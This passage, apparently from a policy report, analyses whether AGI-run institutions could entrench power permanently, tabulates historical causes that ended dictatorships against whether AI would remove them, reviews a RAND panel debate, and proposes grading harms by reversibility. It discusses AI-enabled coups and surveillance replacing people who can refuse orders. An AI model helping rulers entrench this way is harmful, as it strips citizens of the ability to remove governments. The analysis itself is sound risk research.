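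The second premise is that institutions run by AGI would competently pursue those goals. This requires developers to know how to make very capable systems do what someone intends, even in situations nobody foresaw. An instruction such as "protect the constitution" may have no clear meaning in 500 years. Finnveden and colleagues would answer that the system could consult a preserved AI model of the people who wrote it. That would help the system interpret the instruction, but only if developers had already learned how to make AI reliably do what someone intends.

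The last premise is that such an institution could defeat every threat to it. This is most plausible if the institution already dominates the world economically and militarily. The argument's conclusion is that, if all the premises hold, the institution could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

The takeover case does not satisfy the last premise, because a country of 50 million people has neighbours, rivals and trading partners. Its government, which only wants to avoid losing elections, also has an easier task than the regimes Caplan studied. He argues that most of their brutality served to remake human behaviour, and that they needed only a small part of it to stay in power. Mexico's ruling party stayed in office for 71 years, until 2000, without trying to control everything its citizens did. This shows that a party can rule for decades without AGI, but it is not evidence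 that one could rule forever.

### What has ended dictatorships

According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI*, even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely lasted more than a few decades, usually because of resistance, war or succession. Rulers' mistakes and economic failure have also helped end authoritarian governments. The table gives an example of each cause and a judgement about whether AI would remove it.

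| Cause | Example | Would AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | Francisco Franco died in 1975, and Spain held free elections in 1977 | Partly: software could follow a dead ruler's orders, but his heirs might fight over who controls it |
| Mass protest | East Germany, 1989 | Largely, if police could identify organisers before a protest grew |
| Refusal or revolt by soldiers | Portugal, 1974, when officers overthrew the government | Largely, but only once machines could do soldiers' jobs |
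| Defeat in war | Nazi Germany, 1945 | No, unless rival countries lacked comparable AI |
| A ruler's mistake | Augusto Pinochet lost a 1988 referendum on extending his rule in Chile | Partly: he might have had better information about voters |
| Economic failure | Soviet Union, 1991 | Uncertain: AI could raise output, and a ruler could still waste it |

AI would do most to remove the causes that depend on large numbers of people inside the country, which is why the work on AI-enabled coups treats the loss of people who can refuse orders as so dangerous. AI would do least to remove foreign armies as a cause, unless one country gained a lasting lead in the technology.

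It is harder to judge whether AI would keep rulers from making mistakes. A ruler who can read everyone's messages might see that he would lose a referendum and cancel it. But people who know that the government reads their messages will hide what they think, and officials might adjust the software to give the ruler good news. Costa Rica's government made a different kind of mistake in 1948. It annulled an election result, misjudged how people would react, and set off a civil war that ended with a return to democracy. Better information about public opinion might not have prevented that misjudgment.

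### The disagreement at RAND

On the RAND panel, Benjamin Boudreaux and Jonathan Welburn disagreed about whether the damage from AI would last. Boudreaux thought AI posed an existential risk. He argued that even with everyone alive, humanity could suffer unrecoverable harm if people stopped doing meaningful things and lost their connections with one another.

Welburn thought humanity could recover. His worst case was a society in which the owners of capital also own the new technology and make all the decisions, which would undermine democratic norms. He described this as a "temporary state that could have generations of harm". Nidhi Kalra agreed and pointed to humans' resilience over millions of years.

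The panellists disagree less in practice than they seem to. A harm that lasts for generations is permanent for most of the people who live through it, so a government would want to prevent it whichever panellist was right. The main question is whether people could still repair the damage. Welburn expects humanity to create policies that end the bad period, while Boudreaux worries about harm to the institutions and agency people would need to create them. Kalra's evidence doesn't settle this, because a species can survive for millions of years while many of its members live under governments they cannot remove.

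History supports Welburn for a single country, since even long dictatorships have ended. Boudreaux's worry is more convincing for a change that affects every country at once, because no unaffected country could help the others or serve as a model. Nobody has observed such a change, so it is too early to be confident either way.

### Scoring reversibility

A register can record these judgements in a way that others can check. For each harm, officials could take the following steps:

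1. Name the thing to restore and its condition before the event. Give a service, a piece of land and an institution separate lines, and list deaths and other permanent losses beside them.
2. Estimate the time to restore it, counting from when the damage stops growing. Give a range if the evidence is weak.
3. Estimate the share of what was lost that will return.
4. Estimate the cost of the repair, separately from the cost of the damage.
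5. Name who must act, and say whether the event has weakened them.

Officials could then choose one of four grades. A harm is quickly reversible if at least 90% of what was lost returns within a month, and slowly reversible if that much returns within ten years. It is partly reversible if less than 90% will return or recovery will take more than ten years, but someone knows how to achieve it. The last grade is for harm with no known means of recovery. Officials should lower the grade by one if the event has weakened the people who must act and nobody else could replace them. The cost of repair does not change the grade, but it shows whether the country could afford it.

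The cut-offs are a matter of judgment, like the thresholds in California's law. The table applies them to the two invented cases and to Chernobyl, which has two rows.

| What to restore | Time | Share restored | Cost of repair | Who must act | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments case: the payment service | 4 days | All | Not stated; no property to replace | Banks and payment operators, not weakened | Quickly reversible |
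| Takeover case: competitive elections | About 6 years if the country follows the average turnaround; otherwise decades or unknown | On average all, if there is a turnaround | Unknown | Courts, parties and election officials, all weakened | Partly reversible |
| Chernobyl: the station's electricity | About 20 months | Three of four reactors | No reliable figure | Soviet engineers, not weakened as a group | Partly reversible |
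| Chernobyl: the closed land | Centuries in many places | Little after 40 years | About €2.1 billion to make the wrecked reactor safer, and far more for the land | Ukraine and Belarus, with foreign donors | Partly reversible; no known means nearest the reactor |

Officials would grade the takeover case as slowly reversible if they looked only at the average turnaround. They grade it one step lower because the government has weakened the people who would have to restore elections. The grade is a forecast that would have been wrong for roughly half of past declines, so officials should review it every year. If the score were still 0.25 ten years after the decline ended, they would have good reason to lower the grade again.

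Two lines with the same grade can need different responses. More money would speed up work on Chernobyl's land, though it could not make caesium decay faster. In the takeover case, money sent to the government might pay for more surveillance. The government would also control the national register, so an honest grade would probably have to come from an organisation outside the country.
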